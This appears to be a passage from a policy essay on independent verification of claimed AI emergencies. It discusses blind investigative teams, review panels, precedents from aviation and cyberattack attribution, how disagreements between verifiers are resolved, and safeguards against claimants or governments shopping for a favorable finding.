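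Rival states cooperate under these rules. After a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, American investigators helped read its recorders. But the lead country largely controls publication, and three years later China had still not released a final report. Annex 13 also bars representatives from revealing an investigation's findings without the lead country's consent. For claimed emergencies, that restriction should end when the 72-hour report is due, so that a lead country can't silence the other representatives by publishing nothing.

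### Blind teams and a review panel

Investigators who work together can talk each other into the same mistake. A verifier could reduce this risk by having two teams investigate without seeing each other's work. A small preservation team would copy the evidence, record its hashes and give both investigating teams identical sets. Each investigating team would deposit its probability estimates with a court before seeing the other's. The two teams would then have a few hours to compare their reasoning, and the verifier would publish both the original and the revised estimates.

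Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently classify AI incidents under rules set in advance. A verifier's two teams should likewise use different models to read transcripts.

Giving two teams the same evidence would expose a misreading by one of them, but not a forgery that fooled both. A better arrangement would have one team start with the developer's records and the other with those of the victim and the cloud firm. The teams could exchange records after filing their first estimates. This would take time, but the first estimates would come from largely separate evidence.

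A standing panel would need fewer investigators because it would review the lead body's draft instead of repeating the work. The Cryptography Incident Review Group is a rough model. Its website lists 21 members from universities, research institutions and industry, who serve in a personal capacity. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that a security researcher at Anthropic announced the group but stressed that it was independent of the company. When the group launched, its website did not explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. A verifier's panel would need written rules on both. It would also need the power to order another search, because if it could read only what the lead body had collected, it would probably miss the same records the lead body had missed.

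For a decision due in three days, the best arrangement is probably one body that preserves and collects the evidence and two blind teams that assess it. The developer would deal with a single set of investigators, but one team's mistake would not decide the finding. A panel could review the 30-day report, when there is more time.

### Earlier proposals for cyberattacks

People have repeatedly proposed an international body to establish who is behind cyberattacks. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, suggested one in 2014. In 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for an independent organization that would publish evidence linking attacks to particular governments, and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same year, a RAND study commissioned by Microsoft proposed a consortium of experts with no government members.

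Governments have not created such a body. The CyberPeace Institute, which Microsoft helped to fund, opened in Geneva in 2019, but it mainly assists victims and documents attacks. Governments still assign blame themselves, sometimes together. In February 2018, Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia for NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017.

One obstacle is that much of the best evidence comes from spying, and governments don't want to reveal how they got it. They also like to decide for themselves whether to accuse another country. A body that includes the likely suspects might never agree on anything, but RAND's proposed alternative, a body without governments, would have no power to demand records.

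An AI verifier has an easier task in some ways. Much of its evidence would be in company records, which a court can order a company to hand over. It also wouldn't have to work out which government was responsible, because none of the six propositions is about that. If a transcript shows that a person directed the agents, the verifier can report this on Thursday and leave the police or intelligence agencies to find out who that person worked for.

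### When verifiers disagree

Investigators with the same evidence can reach incompatible conclusions. After EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed off Massachusetts in October 1999, killing 217 people, Egypt delegated the investigation to the NTSB. The NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's actions at the controls. Egyptian investigators rejected this finding and pointed to a possible mechanical fault.

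When two verifiers disagree, they should first find out why. If one has seen a cloud bill that the other has not, the first can share it within minutes. If they started from different probabilities, they can publish both and show how much the evidence changed each one. If they interpret the same passage differently, they should publish the passage, or a paraphrase if it is confidential, so that a judge or legislator can form an opinion.

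The law also has to specify what happens if the verifiers still disagree at the deadline. Averaging their estimates is risky because one mistaken or captured verifier could give the government control of every large data center. If one verifier puts the probability that the government needs that control at 10% and the other puts it at 60%, the average is 35%, just above the 33% threshold suggested earlier.

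A better rule would be stricter for more harmful powers, as the thresholds are. Either verifier's approval could be enough to keep one data center isolated, while control of all data centers would require both. With the error rates used earlier and independent mistakes, accepting either approval would let through 19% of false claims but miss only 1% of true ones. Requiring both would let through 1% of false claims and miss 19% of true ones.

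### Shopping for a favorable finding

If the law accepts a confirmation from any verifier, a claimant can keep asking until one agrees. If each verifier independently confirms 10% of false claims, a false claim has a 27% chance of being confirmed by at least one of three verifiers, and a 41% chance with five. A developer could seek a denial in the same way. If three independent verifiers each miss 10% of real emergencies, the developer has a 27% chance of getting at least one denial.

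Verifiers that depend on claimants for fees or cases may also lower their standards to attract them. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities could choose which agencies to pay.

A public register of requests would make it harder for claimants to shop around for a favorable verifier. Every request would go into the register immediately, and a fixed rotation would decide which verifiers took the case. A claimant who withdrew could not start again elsewhere with the same evidence. If a request had to stay secret, the register could record a hash of it and the time. Anyone who cited a favorable finding would also have to name every other verifier they had approached.

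A government can also influence the result by choosing whom to brief. The United States chose which allies to tell about the cryptographic weaknesses, perhaps for good security reasons. But in a claimed emergency, a government could show secret evidence only to sympathetic verifiers and then present their agreement as independent confirmation. Secret evidence should therefore count legally only if every assigned verifier has had the same access to it.
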